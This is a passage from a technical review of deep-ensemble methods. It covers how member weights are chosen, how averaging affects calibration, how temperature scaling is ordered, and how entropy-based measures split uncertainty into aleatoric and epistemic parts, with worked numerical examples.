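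The comparison with the Bayesian ensembles is harder to interpret. Most of them have far fewer members, and on IMDb the equal-weight ensemble needed at least 20 members to match a Bayesian ensemble of seven. But one of the papers that supplied the CIFAR figures reported notably better single networks and deep ensembles than Hauptvogel and Igel did, so its Bayesian ensembles probably had the advantage of better training. On IMDb and on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, Hauptvogel and Igel also limited the total number of training epochs to what the Bayesian methods had used, and deep ensembles of some sizes still did better. The safest conclusion is that the two kinds of ensemble are about equally accurate. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show which has the better log loss or calibration.

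### Where fitting the weights helps

The weights matter more when the members differ in quality. Hauptvogel and Igel also saved several checkpoints (copies of the parameters partway through training) from each run and added them to the ensemble. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, giving all 120 networks equal weight lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0%, and fitting the weights restored it to 79.3%. On CIFAR-10 with the Wide ResNet, the corresponding figures were 96.7%, 96.0% and 96.7%. In both cases, fitting the weights only offset the loss in accuracy from the weak checkpoints. On EyePACS, accuracy rose slightly, from 91.0% with the final networks to 91.3% with fitted weights on all checkpoints, but equal weights gave 91.2%.

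The largest improvement came on IMDb with a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. Eight networks from the ends of eight runs reached 74.1% with fitted weights. Adding the networks from the ends of earlier cycles, for a total of ten per run, raised this to 87.4%, the best IMDb result in the study. Fitted weights also make it unnecessary to decide in advance when to stop training, because they can leave out networks that trained too briefly or too long.

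The guarantees improved much more than the accuracies. With δ = 0.05 and all checkpoints included, the guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet20 rose from 42.5% with equal weights to 74.3% with fitted weights. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, it rose from 0% to 12.7%. Most of the increase for ResNet20 seems to come from removing weak checkpoints. In the experiment with limited training epochs, which used no checkpoints, the guarantee was 71.8% with either set of weights. These figures are for majority voting, which was at most slightly less accurate than averaging probabilities in the main experiments. The guarantees are far below the measured accuracy (93.8% for ResNet20), partly because of the factor of four.

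Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge that the comparison with equal weights isn't fair, since only the fitted ensembles used the extra labelled data. Someone without spare data would have to take them from the training set. To indicate how much accuracy this could lose, they trained each network on a random resample of the training set, which leaves out about a third of the examples. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, the fitted ensemble's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. That loss is much larger than any gain from fitting the weights of final networks in the ensemble, so equal weights are the better choice when labelled data are scarce and the members all come from the same training recipe.

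### Weights that depend on the input

Every method so far uses the same weights for all inputs. If one member is better on some inputs and another on the rest, the weights should vary with x:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_m w_m(x)\,p(y\mid x,\theta_m)$$

A mixture of experts, introduced in 1991, does this with a small gating network that takes x and outputs the weights. *Input Adaptive Bayesian Model Averaging* (Slavutsky, Salazar and Blei, 2025) adds a prior that also depends on x. For each member, it sums the log probabilities of all possible labels on the training inputs and the new input. This sum is highest when the member gives every label the same probability, so the prior favours less confident members. In the paper's example, the training inputs favour member 1 by 5 to 1. If member 1 then gives 95% to one class on the new input and member 2 gives it 73%, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. If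 member 1 gives it 99.3%, the odds reverse to about 6 to 1 for member 2.

A small network then learns weights that give the training labels high probability without moving too far from this prior. Its objective is the weighted mean of the members' separate log probabilities, so training favors the best member on each input. Like the bound on separate errors, this objective does not reward combining members whose mistakes differ. The paper's theorem shows that the weighted average's expected log loss is at most the mean of $-\ln w$ higher than that of any rule that picks one member per input, where $w$ is the weight on the member picked. This extends the $\ln M$ limit for equal weights and would hold however the weights were chosen.

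Slavutsky and colleagues report the best results in a simulation, on cancer drug response and on card fraud. They also give figures for four standard datasets, including these three:

| | Equal weights | Posterior weights | Mixture of experts | Input-adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals, root mean squared error | 0.491 | 0.447 | 0.581 | 0.433 |
| Credit risk, accuracy | 67.6% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 68.4% |
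| Credit risk, calibration error | 0.172 | 0.174 | 0.296 | 0.175 |
| Spam, accuracy | 70.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Spam, calibration error | 0.163 | 0.169 | 0.095 | 0.146 |

The gains in accuracy over the best alternative are small compared with the variation between runs, which is about 3 to 5 points on the two classification tasks, and the calibration error is not the lowest on either task. The members were also different kinds of model, and on these datasets each used a different subset of the features, so each could be expected to do better on some inputs. Networks that differ only in their random seeds specialise less, which leaves less for fitted weights to exploit.

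### A posterior for the averaged prediction

Stacking needs a finite list of members. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, apply the same aim to a distribution q over all possible parameters. The ordinary posterior is the distribution q that minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i}\int\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}$$

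A predictively oriented posterior minimises the same expression with the logarithm outside the integral:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i}\ln\int p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\,q(\theta)\,d\theta+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})}{n}$$

The first expression averages the log losses of single models, so with enough data the best q concentrates on the best model. The second takes the log loss of the averaged prediction, so the best q stays spread over several models as long as a mixture predicts better than any single model. McLatchie and colleagues also allow other proper scoring rules and a different strength for the prior term.

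They prove that, under regularity conditions and with enough data, the new posterior predicts better than the ordinary one whenever some mixture predicts better than every individual model in the class. If one model in the class is exactly right, the two posteriors predict almost equally well, and the difference shrinks roughly like $\ln n/\sqrt n$. If some mixture reproduces the true distribution exactly, the new posterior's predictions converge to that distribution, and its 90% prediction intervals eventually contain 90% of outcomes.

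In an artificial example, points lie in a square, and the label is always 0 in the top left quarter, always 1 in the bottom right quarter, and a coin flip in the other two. The model is logistic regression, so each member has a single straight boundary. The ordinary posterior concentrates on one diagonal line and becomes overconfident in the coin-flip quarters. The new posterior divides its weight between different boundaries. For example, a vertical and a horizontal line predict the same label in the two predictable quarters and opposite labels in the others, so mixing them evenly gives the correct 50% there.

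McLatchie and colleagues predicted the redshift of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression. The ordinary posterior's intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90%, because the data have a longer tail than the model allows. The new posterior had much better coverage and a lower log loss in cross-validation. On 5,988 golf putts, the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, which they interpret as a possible sign of two groups of golfers. Such peaks show that one logistic curve doesn't fit everyone, but the posterior could also be mixing curves to make up for the logistic curve having the wrong shape.

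The method is not yet practical for large networks. It moves many interacting copies of the parameters at once, and McLatchie and colleagues call simple versions infeasible in high dimensions. Hauptvogel and Igel describe how Ortega and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried training the members of a deep ensemble jointly on a related objective. For networks as large as ResNet20, joint training hardly increased the members' diversity, and the ensembles did no better than equally weighted ensembles of separately trained members.

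## How averaging changes confidence and calibration

Equal, posterior and fitted weights all give a weighted mean of the members' probabilities. Averaging generally lowers confidence, which helps only if the members were too confident.

Entropy shows this most simply. It measures how evenly a predictive distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, if all K classes are equally likely. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of the averaged distribution is never below the members' mean entropy. In the running example, the members have entropies of 0.39, 0.85 and 0.90 nats, with a mean of 0.71, and the equal-weight average of their distributions has an entropy of 0.88.

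The average's confidence is also at most the members' mean confidence, because no member gives the average's top class more probability than it gives its own top class. In the example, the average's confidence is 0.53 and the members' mean is 0.68. The two are equal only if all members share a top class. Neither argument uses the labels, so averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high.

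### Disagreement and calibration

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the effect on calibration for two classes. Let p be the probability given to class 1, and let Y be 1 if that class is true and 0 otherwise. They define the deviation from calibration as

$$\mathrm{DC}(p)=E\big[(Y-p)^2-p(1-p)\big]$$

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the squared error one would expect if p were correct. A positive deviation indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. A calibrated forecast has a deviation of zero, although zero doesn't prove calibration, since errors on different inputs can cancel. For a weighted average of members,

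$$\mathrm{DC}\Big(\sum_m w_mp_m\Big)=\sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{DC}(p_m)-\sum_m\sum_k w_mw_k\,E\big[(p_m-p_k)^2\big]$$

The average's deviation equals the members' mean deviation minus their mean squared disagreement, which is twice the variance of their predictions. Half of this decrease is the usual reduction in squared error from averaging, and the other half comes from the rise in p(1 − p).

Two equally weighted members might give class 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Their variance is 0.01 for each of the two classes, so averaging lowers the deviation by 0.02. If the members' deviations cancel on inputs like this one, class 1 must be true 75% of the time, which makes 0.8 too high and 0.6 too low. The average, 0.7, is five percentage points too low.

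When members are overconfident, averaging therefore brings the deviation closer to zero, as long as it falls by less than twice its original value. When calibrated members disagree, their average is underconfident, and the average of underconfident members is even more underconfident than they are.

### Calibrated members, uncalibrated average

Before deep ensembles existed, Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. For two classes, this follows directly from the identity above, because the members' deviations are zero and the average's is negative. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the average becomes less sharp as the forecasts become more diverse.

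Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and two doctors each use a different test. Each test is right 90% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent given the patient's condition. Each doctor reports a 90% or a 10% probability of disease, and both are calibrated.

| Doctors' probabilities | Share of patients | Average | Actually ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 41% | 90% | 98.8% |
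| 90% and 10% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 10% | 41% | 10% | 1.2% |

Averaging two doctors' probabilities gives a correct result when they disagree but an underconfident one when they agree. If each doctor reports 90% after a different positive test, the average is still 90%, even though two positive tests are stronger evidence than one.

Networks trained on the same data don't have separate evidence in this sense. Wu and Gales (2021) give an argument in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that applies to these networks too, because it requires only that confidence match accuracy over the whole dataset.

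1. If each member is calibrated in this sense, the members' mean confidence equals their mean accuracy.
2. The average's confidence is at most the members' mean confidence.
3. If the average is calibrated as well, its accuracy is therefore at most the members' mean accuracy.

People build ensembles to beat that mean accuracy. When an ensemble of calibrated members does beat it, its average must be underconfident.

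The exact posterior-weighted average is calibrated when the assumptions behind it hold, but it is not an exception, because its members are overconfident. In the earlier two-coin example, predictions of 90% and 10% are both too extreme for somebody who doesn't know which coin is being used. Each has a deviation of 0.32, which is balanced by a disagreement term of 0.32. Calibrating posterior samples one at a time before averaging would upset this balance.

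### Temperature scaling and the order of work

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a positive number T. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The usual way to choose T is to minimise log loss on validation data while keeping the network's parameters fixed. A probability average has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of its probabilities serve the same purpose:

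$$p_k^{(T)}=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_jp_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of T = 0.5 changes the running example's average from (0.533, 0.400, 0.067) to (0.63, 0.36, 0.01). It also makes the doctors' average perfectly calibrated, because it raises 90% to 98.8% and leaves 50% unchanged.

An ensemble allows three orders of work.

- Calibrate, then average. Each member gets its own temperature, fitted to that member's predictions.
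- Fit one shared temperature through the average. Every member's logits are divided by the same T, which minimises the log loss of the averaged prediction.
- Average, then calibrate. A single temperature adjusts the finished average. Rahaman and Thiery call this "pool-then-calibrate".

The first order has the problem just described. Rahaman and Thiery found that the temperature fitted in the second order leaves the members slightly overconfident, so their average is close to calibrated. The third order does about as well, is simpler, and never changes the predicted class. Ranjan and Gneiting had proposed the third order for probability forecasts in 2010, with a fitted beta distribution instead of a temperature. Rahaman and Thiery found no consistent gain from replacing the mean with a median or dropping outlying predictions before averaging.

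Their clearest test uses all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. Calibration errors in this section are in percentage points.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Calibrated single networks | 70.8% | 2.1 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
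| Average, then calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

The original networks were overconfident, and averaging reduced their calibration error from 9.8 to 5.9. The remaining error is probably underconfidence, because the best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Calibrating the networks before averaging them more than doubled the average's error, to 13.2.

Wu and Gales's argument accounts for part of that 13.2. The calibrated networks' mean confidence is at most 72.9%, the sum of their accuracy and their calibration error. The averaged prediction is correct 78.4% of the time, and its mean confidence cannot exceed that of the networks, so its calibration error must be at least 5.5. The rest presumably comes from images on which the networks predict different classes, where averaging lowers confidence further.

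Even this badly calibrated average has a much lower log loss than a calibrated single network (0.859 against 1.07), so averaging alone helps more here than calibration alone. Doing both in the right order requires fitting only one extra number.

### Members that start out underconfident

Many training recipes now make networks less confident. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Rahaman and Thiery found that it typically produces underconfident networks, which averaging then makes worse. They trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

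| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, no mixup | 63.7% | 20.7 | 1.509 |
| Single network, mixup | 66.5% | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| Average of 30 networks, mixup | 70.7% | 13.9 | 0.961 |
| The same method, calibrated after averaging | 69.9% | 3.3 | 0.910 |

The last row's networks trained on 950 images, since 50 went to fitting the temperature, which probably explains the slightly lower accuracy.

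Other ways of obtaining members give the same pattern. With mixup on the full CIFAR-100 training set, averaging 20 members raised the calibration error from 4.9 to 9.1 for dropout and from 3.3 to 5.5 for SWAG.

A temperature tuned on validation data corrects the average's calibration only for similar data. Rahaman and Thiery sorted CIFAR-10 test images by their distance from the nearest training image, using a representation learned without labels. Predictions became more overconfident as the distance grew, with or without strong mixup. A single temperature below 1 sharpens all predictions, including those on distant images that were already too confident.

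### How the number of members matters

If the members are independent draws from the same training procedure, the expected disagreement term for M equally weighted members is $2\sigma^2(1-1/M)$, where σ² is the variance of the predictions across training runs. Half of the eventual fall in the deviation therefore comes with the second member, and three quarters with the first four. Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect of ensemble size in the same small-data setting:

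| Members | 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the average | 7.3 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Calibration error after calibrating the average | – | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Brier score of the average | 0.464 | 0.440 | 0.435 | 0.432 |
| Brier score after calibrating the average | – | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.406 |

The values in the first row stay within 0.2 points of 7.3 + 7(1 − 1/M). Calibration error and the deviation are different measures, so the theory doesn't require such a close match, but the shape is consistent with it. The Brier score improves while calibration gets worse, and calibrating the average improves the Brier score further. Since the best temperature depends on M, anyone who adds or removes members should fit it again.

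### What later studies found

Wu and Gales tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-100. The best temperature was consistently lower for the average than for the members. The benefit of recalibrating the average depended on the network design. Scaling lowered its calibration error from 11.6 to 2.2 for LeNet, a small and old design, and from 3.2 to 1.8 for a Wide ResNet. For one of two DenseNets the error stayed at 1.6, so the original members must have been overconfident by about the amount that averaging corrects.

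Wu and Gales chose their temperatures to minimise calibration error instead of log loss. For the other DenseNet, this lowered the calibration error from 2.5 to 1.8 but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. They also tried six temperatures, one for each range of the average's confidence, because a single temperature moves all predictions in the same direction. The calibration error then fell to 1.3 for this DenseNet and 1.2 for the Wide ResNet, but rose slightly for the other two designs.

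A 2025 comparison, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, extends the tests beyond images, with four or eight networks per ensemble. These are the calibration errors of the averages when 5% of the training data served as a validation set for all members:

| Task | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Chemical compounds (NCI1) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
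| Forest cover from map data | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| News topics | 2.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

Separate temperatures made the average worse on three of the four tasks. A shared temperature did at least as well as separate ones on every task, but it improved on the unscaled average only on the first and third, and only slightly. It made the average worse on the chemical compounds, where the validation set had only about 160 examples. With about 33 examples, the error reached 8.4, against 3.4 without scaling. Larger validation sets leave less data for training. In a separate check, fitting a shared temperature gave nearly the same log loss and calibration error as calibrating after averaging.

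The same study found that temperature scaling added no significant benefit when all members stopped training together, at the point where the validation loss of their average no longer improved. This let them train longer than the usual method, which stops each network when its own validation loss no longer improves. The members' own log loss and calibration generally got worse, but their average had a lower log loss and fewer errors than with separate stopping.

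Averaging can also correct too little. Without weight decay, single networks on the chemical compounds had a calibration error of 14.3, and averaging four of them reduced it only to 10.5. Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) found in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* that averaging ten networks consistently improved calibration on seven datasets about problems such as buckling columns, and that temperature scaling added little. This is consistent with Rahaman and Thiery's theory, because it is what one would see if the networks were overconfident and their disagreement roughly offset that overconfidence.

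For deep ensembles, the sensible default is to average the members' predictions without adjusting them first, then fit one temperature to the average if there are enough validation data. Fitting the temperature may help very little if the average is already well calibrated, and the validation data will show whether it is.

### Do logit averaging or unequal weights avoid the problem?

Logit averaging lowers confidence less than probability averaging does. For two members at 0.8 and 0.6 it gives 0.710, slightly above their mean of 0.70, so the second step of Wu and Gales's argument fails and the argument doesn't apply to it. But 0.710 is still well below the 0.75 that calibration required in that example, and for the two doctors both methods give the same results.

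Satopää proves a more general limit in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*. When calibrated forecasters have different information, a rule cannot make full use of the information in their forecasts if its result is strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever they disagree. The only exception is when the forecasters' information sets are uncountably large, which no real forecaster's are. The limit applies to ordinary means and to logit averaging for two classes. A temperature below 1 avoids the limit because it can push the result outside the range of the forecasts.

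Which average works better depends on how confident the members were originally. Probability averaging reduces confidence more, and this improved calibration for Kiss and colleagues' pairs of networks, while logit averaging did better on Burenko and Vetrov's pairs of ImageNet photographs. With logit averaging, dividing every member's logits by the temperature T before averaging gives the same result as dividing the average by T.

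The effect remains with unequal weights because Rahaman and Thiery's identity holds for any fixed weights. The disagreement term disappears only if all members with positive weight make the same predictions. Concentrating the weight on one member makes this term small but loses most of the benefit of averaging. The identity doesn't cover weights that vary with the input, but averaging two predictions of 90% with such weights still cannot give more than 90%.

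Wu and Gales tested fitted weights on four network designs. They calibrated an ensemble of ten networks for each design, then chose the weights that gave the validation labels the highest probability, as in stacking. The Wide ResNet got a weight of 0.49 and LeNet got 0.02. The combination was still slightly underconfident, and applying another temperature to it lowered its calibration error from 2.2 to 1.2.

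For forecasts of a number, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that probability averaging tends to widen the distribution. They give this as a reason it works well when the members' distributions are too narrow, which agrees with what Schulz and colleagues later found for neural networks. One of Gneiting and Ranjan's alternatives adjusts the spread of the members' distributions while combining them, so the result can be narrower or wider as the data require.

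### Comparisons without recalibration

Differences in confidence can distort comparisons between ways of combining ensemble members. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that log losses should be compared only after setting each method's temperature to its best value. Otherwise, a method can score better just because its default confidence happens to suit the test data.

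Test-time augmentation runs the networks on several altered copies of each test image and averages the predictions. In one ImageNet example, adding it to a deep ensemble made the log loss worse before temperature scaling and better afterwards. The extra averaging had improved the predictions but left them with the wrong confidence, so comparing log losses without temperature scaling ranked the two methods wrongly.

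Recalibration also narrowed the gap between Bayesian and ordinary single networks. On three standard network designs, ordinary networks with a fitted temperature matched variational approximations, dropout and one form of the Laplace approximation in most cases. Ashukha and colleagues measured each method by the number of independently trained networks needed to equal it. Most of the popular methods averaged dozens of samples but did only as well as a deep ensemble of a few networks.

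The same kind of correction applies to Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 results. Without temperature scaling, averaging lowers the log loss from 1.17 to 0.782, a gain of 0.39. With a temperature fitted to both the single networks and the average, it lowers the loss from 1.07 to 0.770, a gain of 0.30. Nearly a quarter of the apparent benefit of averaging was therefore available to a single network with almost no extra computation.

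A fair test fits the temperature on data that aren't used for scoring. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half, score on the other, and then swap the halves. They repeat this with five random splits and average the results. They advise against ranking methods by expected calibration error, because its bias can differ between models. Even with a variant designed to fix some of its faults, the ranking of ensembling methods changed with the number of bins and a cut-off for small probabilities.

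## What uncertainty scores measure under each predictor

In the running example, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.88 nats, compared with a mean of 0.71 nats for the individual members. The difference measures how much the members disagree, and most uncertainty scores for ensembles are based on it.

### Splitting the entropy of the average

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, as with a coin known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right, and total uncertainty includes both. Write $p_m$ for member m's predictive distribution and $\bar p=\sum_m w_mp_m$ for the average. By definition,

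$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k\bar p(k)\ln\bar p(k)=-\sum_m w_m\sum_k p_m(k)\ln\bar p(k)$$

Adding and subtracting $\ln p_m(k)$ inside the last sum gives

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\sum_m w_mH(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\Vert\,\bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer, in nats, from learning which member is right. In the example, the three divergences are 0.353, 0.046 and 0.111, with a mean of 0.170, so the split is 0.88 = 0.71 + 0.17. Mutual information is zero only if all members with positive weight make the same prediction, and it never exceeds ln M. *probly* (2026) still describes this split as standard practice.

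Both scores depend on the members' weights. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the total rises slightly to 0.91, but the mutual information falls to 0.07 because member 1, the unusual one, now has a weight of only 0.1. If posterior weighting puts nearly all the weight on one trained network, the mutual information is close to zero, however much the other networks disagree.

The split also requires the plain average of the probabilities. Sharpening the example's average with a temperature of 0.5 lowers its entropy to 0.70. Subtracting the original members' mean entropy of 0.71 then gives a negative value for epistemic uncertainty. Anyone who recalibrates an average should compute the split from the unadjusted probabilities.

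### What disappears when only the average remains

Two ensembles with two members each can have the same average for opposite reasons:

| | Probabilities of class A | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Split | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The two ensembles differ in the same way as the earlier fair coin and the coin that always lands the same way. Finding out which member is right would settle the answer only for the split ensemble, but you can't distinguish the two from their average alone.

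*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to any agent that holds one precise distribution. A fixed member and a network built from the members' average parameters each hold one such distribution, so measuring their epistemic uncertainty requires other networks for comparison.

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, keep a set of distributions instead of an average. For every group of classes, they take the lowest probability any member gives it. In the running example, A gets at least 0.30, B and C at least 0.05 each, and "A or B" at least 0.90. These lower limits assign 0.40 of the probability to single classes and the remaining 0.60 to pairs. Multiplying the probability assigned to each group by the logarithm of the group's size, then adding the results, gives a "non-specificity"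 of 0.60 × ln 2, or 0.42. Averaging the members first would reduce it to zero. The score ignores the members' weights, so copying a member doesn't change it, but a single poor member can change it a lot.

### Nine measures from two choices

The standard split doesn't say which predictor it describes. Schweighofer and colleagues make this explicit by starting from the cross-entropy between the predicting model's distribution p and the true distribution q:

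$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q)=-\sum_kp(k)\ln q(k)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The entropy is the aleatoric part, which here means the uncertainty in the predicting model's own answers. The divergence is the epistemic part, the additional uncertainty from using this model instead of the true one.

To compute this as a score, we have to choose a predicting model and a stand-in for the unknown truth. The predicting model can be a given member, the average or a fresh draw. The stand-in can be one reference model, the average, or each possible model in turn, weighted by its posterior probability. In the table, member 1 is the given member g, member 2 is the reference r, and the last column is the sum of the two parts. Rounding affects the last digit of two sums.

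| Predicting model | Stand-in for the truth | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given member | Reference model | $H(p_g)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\Vert p_r)$ | 0.394 + 0.610 = 1.004 |
| Given member | Average | $H(p_g)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\Vert\bar p)$ | 0.394 + 0.353 = 0.747 |
| Given member | Each possible model | $H(p_g)$ | $\sum_jw_j\mathrm{KL}(p_g\Vert p_j)$ | 0.394 + 0.480 = 0.874 |
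| Average | Reference model | $H(\bar p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\Vert p_r)$ | 0.882 + 0.045 = 0.928 |
| Average | Average | $H(\bar p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\Vert\bar p)=0$ | 0.882 + 0 = 0.882 |
| Average | Each possible model | $H(\bar p)$ | $\sum_jw_j\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\Vert p_j)$ | 0.882 + 0.245 = 1.127 |
| Fresh draw | Reference model | $\sum_mw_mH(p_m)$ | $\sum_mw_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert p_r)$ | 0.712 + 0.215 = 0.928 |
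| Fresh draw | Average | $\sum_mw_mH(p_m)$ | $\sum_mw_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert\bar p)$ | 0.712 + 0.170 = 0.882 |
| Fresh draw | Each possible model | $\sum_mw_mH(p_m)$ | $\sum_m\sum_jw_mw_j\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert p_j)$ | 0.712 + 0.415 = 1.127 |

The standard split is in the eighth row, where a newly drawn model predicts and the average stands in for the truth. A single reference model makes sense, for example, when a small language model drafts text and a larger one checks it.

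### How the nine are related

For each stand-in, the average and the fresh draw have the same total. This follows from the cross-entropy being linear in its first argument:

$$\sum_mw_m\,\mathrm{CE}(p_m,q)=-\sum_k\Big(\sum_mw_mp_m(k)\Big)\ln q(k)=\mathrm{CE}(\bar p,q)$$

The aleatoric parts differ because the average's is $H(\bar p)$, which exceeds the members' mean entropy by the mutual information. Since the totals are equal, the average's epistemic part is smaller by the same amount, which in the example is 0.170 for every stand-in.

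With each possible model as the stand-in, this gives

$$\underbrace{\sum_m\sum_jw_mw_j\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert p_j)}_{0.415}=\underbrace{\sum_mw_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert\bar p)}_{0.170}+\underbrace{\sum_jw_j\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\Vert p_j)}_{0.245}$$

The left side is the expected pairwise divergence. The literature calls the last term reverse mutual information.

The same disagreement between members can count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the predictor. If the average serves as both the predictor and the stand-in for the truth, all 0.882 nats count as aleatoric even though the members disagree as much as before, so it would be a mistake to read that number as noise in the data.

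These equalities hold only if both sides use the same members and weights. The totals can differ if someone chooses accurate networks for prediction and more varied ones to represent the possible truths. The double sum above also compares each member with itself, which always gives zero. When the members are sampled from the posterior, an estimate of the divergence between two independent draws should leave out these self-comparisons, which raises the example's 0.415 to 0.622. With ten members, the correction is only 11%.

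### Scoring the prediction against the truth

In the cross-entropy above, the answers come from the predicting model and the true distribution scores them. Log loss works the other way round, with labels from the truth and a score from the prediction. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, use this second order. Suppose that one of the three members is exactly right and each is equally likely to be the one:

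| Predictor | Expected log loss | Excess over the expected noise, 0.712 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, fixed | 1.454 | 0.742 |
| Fresh draw | 1.127 | 0.415 |
| Average | 0.882 | 0.170 |

If each member might be the truth, the average's excess loss is the mutual information and the fresh draw's is the pairwise divergence. The standard split therefore describes the average in this case, but it describes a fresh draw if the average stands in for the truth. When the members nearly agree, mutual information and reverse mutual information are almost equal, and the fresh draw has about twice the excess loss of the average, as in the earlier results on posterior draws.

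Schweighofer and colleagues prefer their order because its aleatoric part is the entropy of the model in use, whereas the other order needs the entropy of the true distribution, which is unknown. Their reason is fair when the aim is to describe a given network. The other order seems more useful for comparing predictors because it gives the loss that people measure.

Neither order escapes the need for a truth to compare with. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show what a score computed from the members alone leaves out. In the case of a fresh draw and a true distribution q, their result is

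$$\sum_mw_m\,\mathrm{CE}(p_m,q)=\sum_mw_mH(p_m)+\sum_mw_m\mathrm{KL}(p_m\Vert\bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\Vert\,q)$$

The last term is called grounding. If every member gives the same wrong answer with 99% confidence, the first two terms are close to zero and only the grounding term is large. Computing it requires knowing q.

### Is the average a plausible truth?

Mutual information, the standard measure, has a weakness if it is read as comparing a fresh draw with the truth. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) points out that the average need not match any model with positive posterior probability. The two coins from earlier land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is 0.5, which is neither coin's probability. The paper proposes using the expected pairwise divergence instead, which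 compares each model with models that could be true. For the coins, this divergence is 0.88 nats, while the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

The objection no longer applies if the average is the predictor. Mutual information then measures the average's expected extra log loss from not knowing which coin it is, even if no coin has a probability of 0.5. The pairwise divergence would overstate that loss because it measures the expected extra loss of predicting with a freshly drawn member.

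The pairwise divergence can also be infinite, because $\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert q)$ is infinite when q gives zero probability to a class that has positive probability under p. For the two certain, opposite members, mutual information is 0.69 and the pairwise divergence is infinite. In theory, a softmax never outputs exactly zero, but two members that give class A probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.999999 still have a pairwise divergence of 6.9. One such pair can dominate the score of a whole ensemble. If the average is the stand-in, the score stays finite for both the average and the fresh draw.

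Alamri and colleagues consider the infinite penalty an advantage because it penalizes confident belief in outcomes that the true distribution doesn't support. This holds if q is the true distribution, but if q comes from another trained network, the tiny probability it assigns to an outcome may itself be wrong.

### Noise, conflict and ignorance

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) raises broader objections to the standard split. One is that the members' mean entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. In the running example, the true entropy is 0.39 if member 1 is right and 0.90 if member 3 is. If no member is right, it could be anything from 0 to 1.10. In most of the paper's experiments, the mean entropy also fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the data stayed the same.

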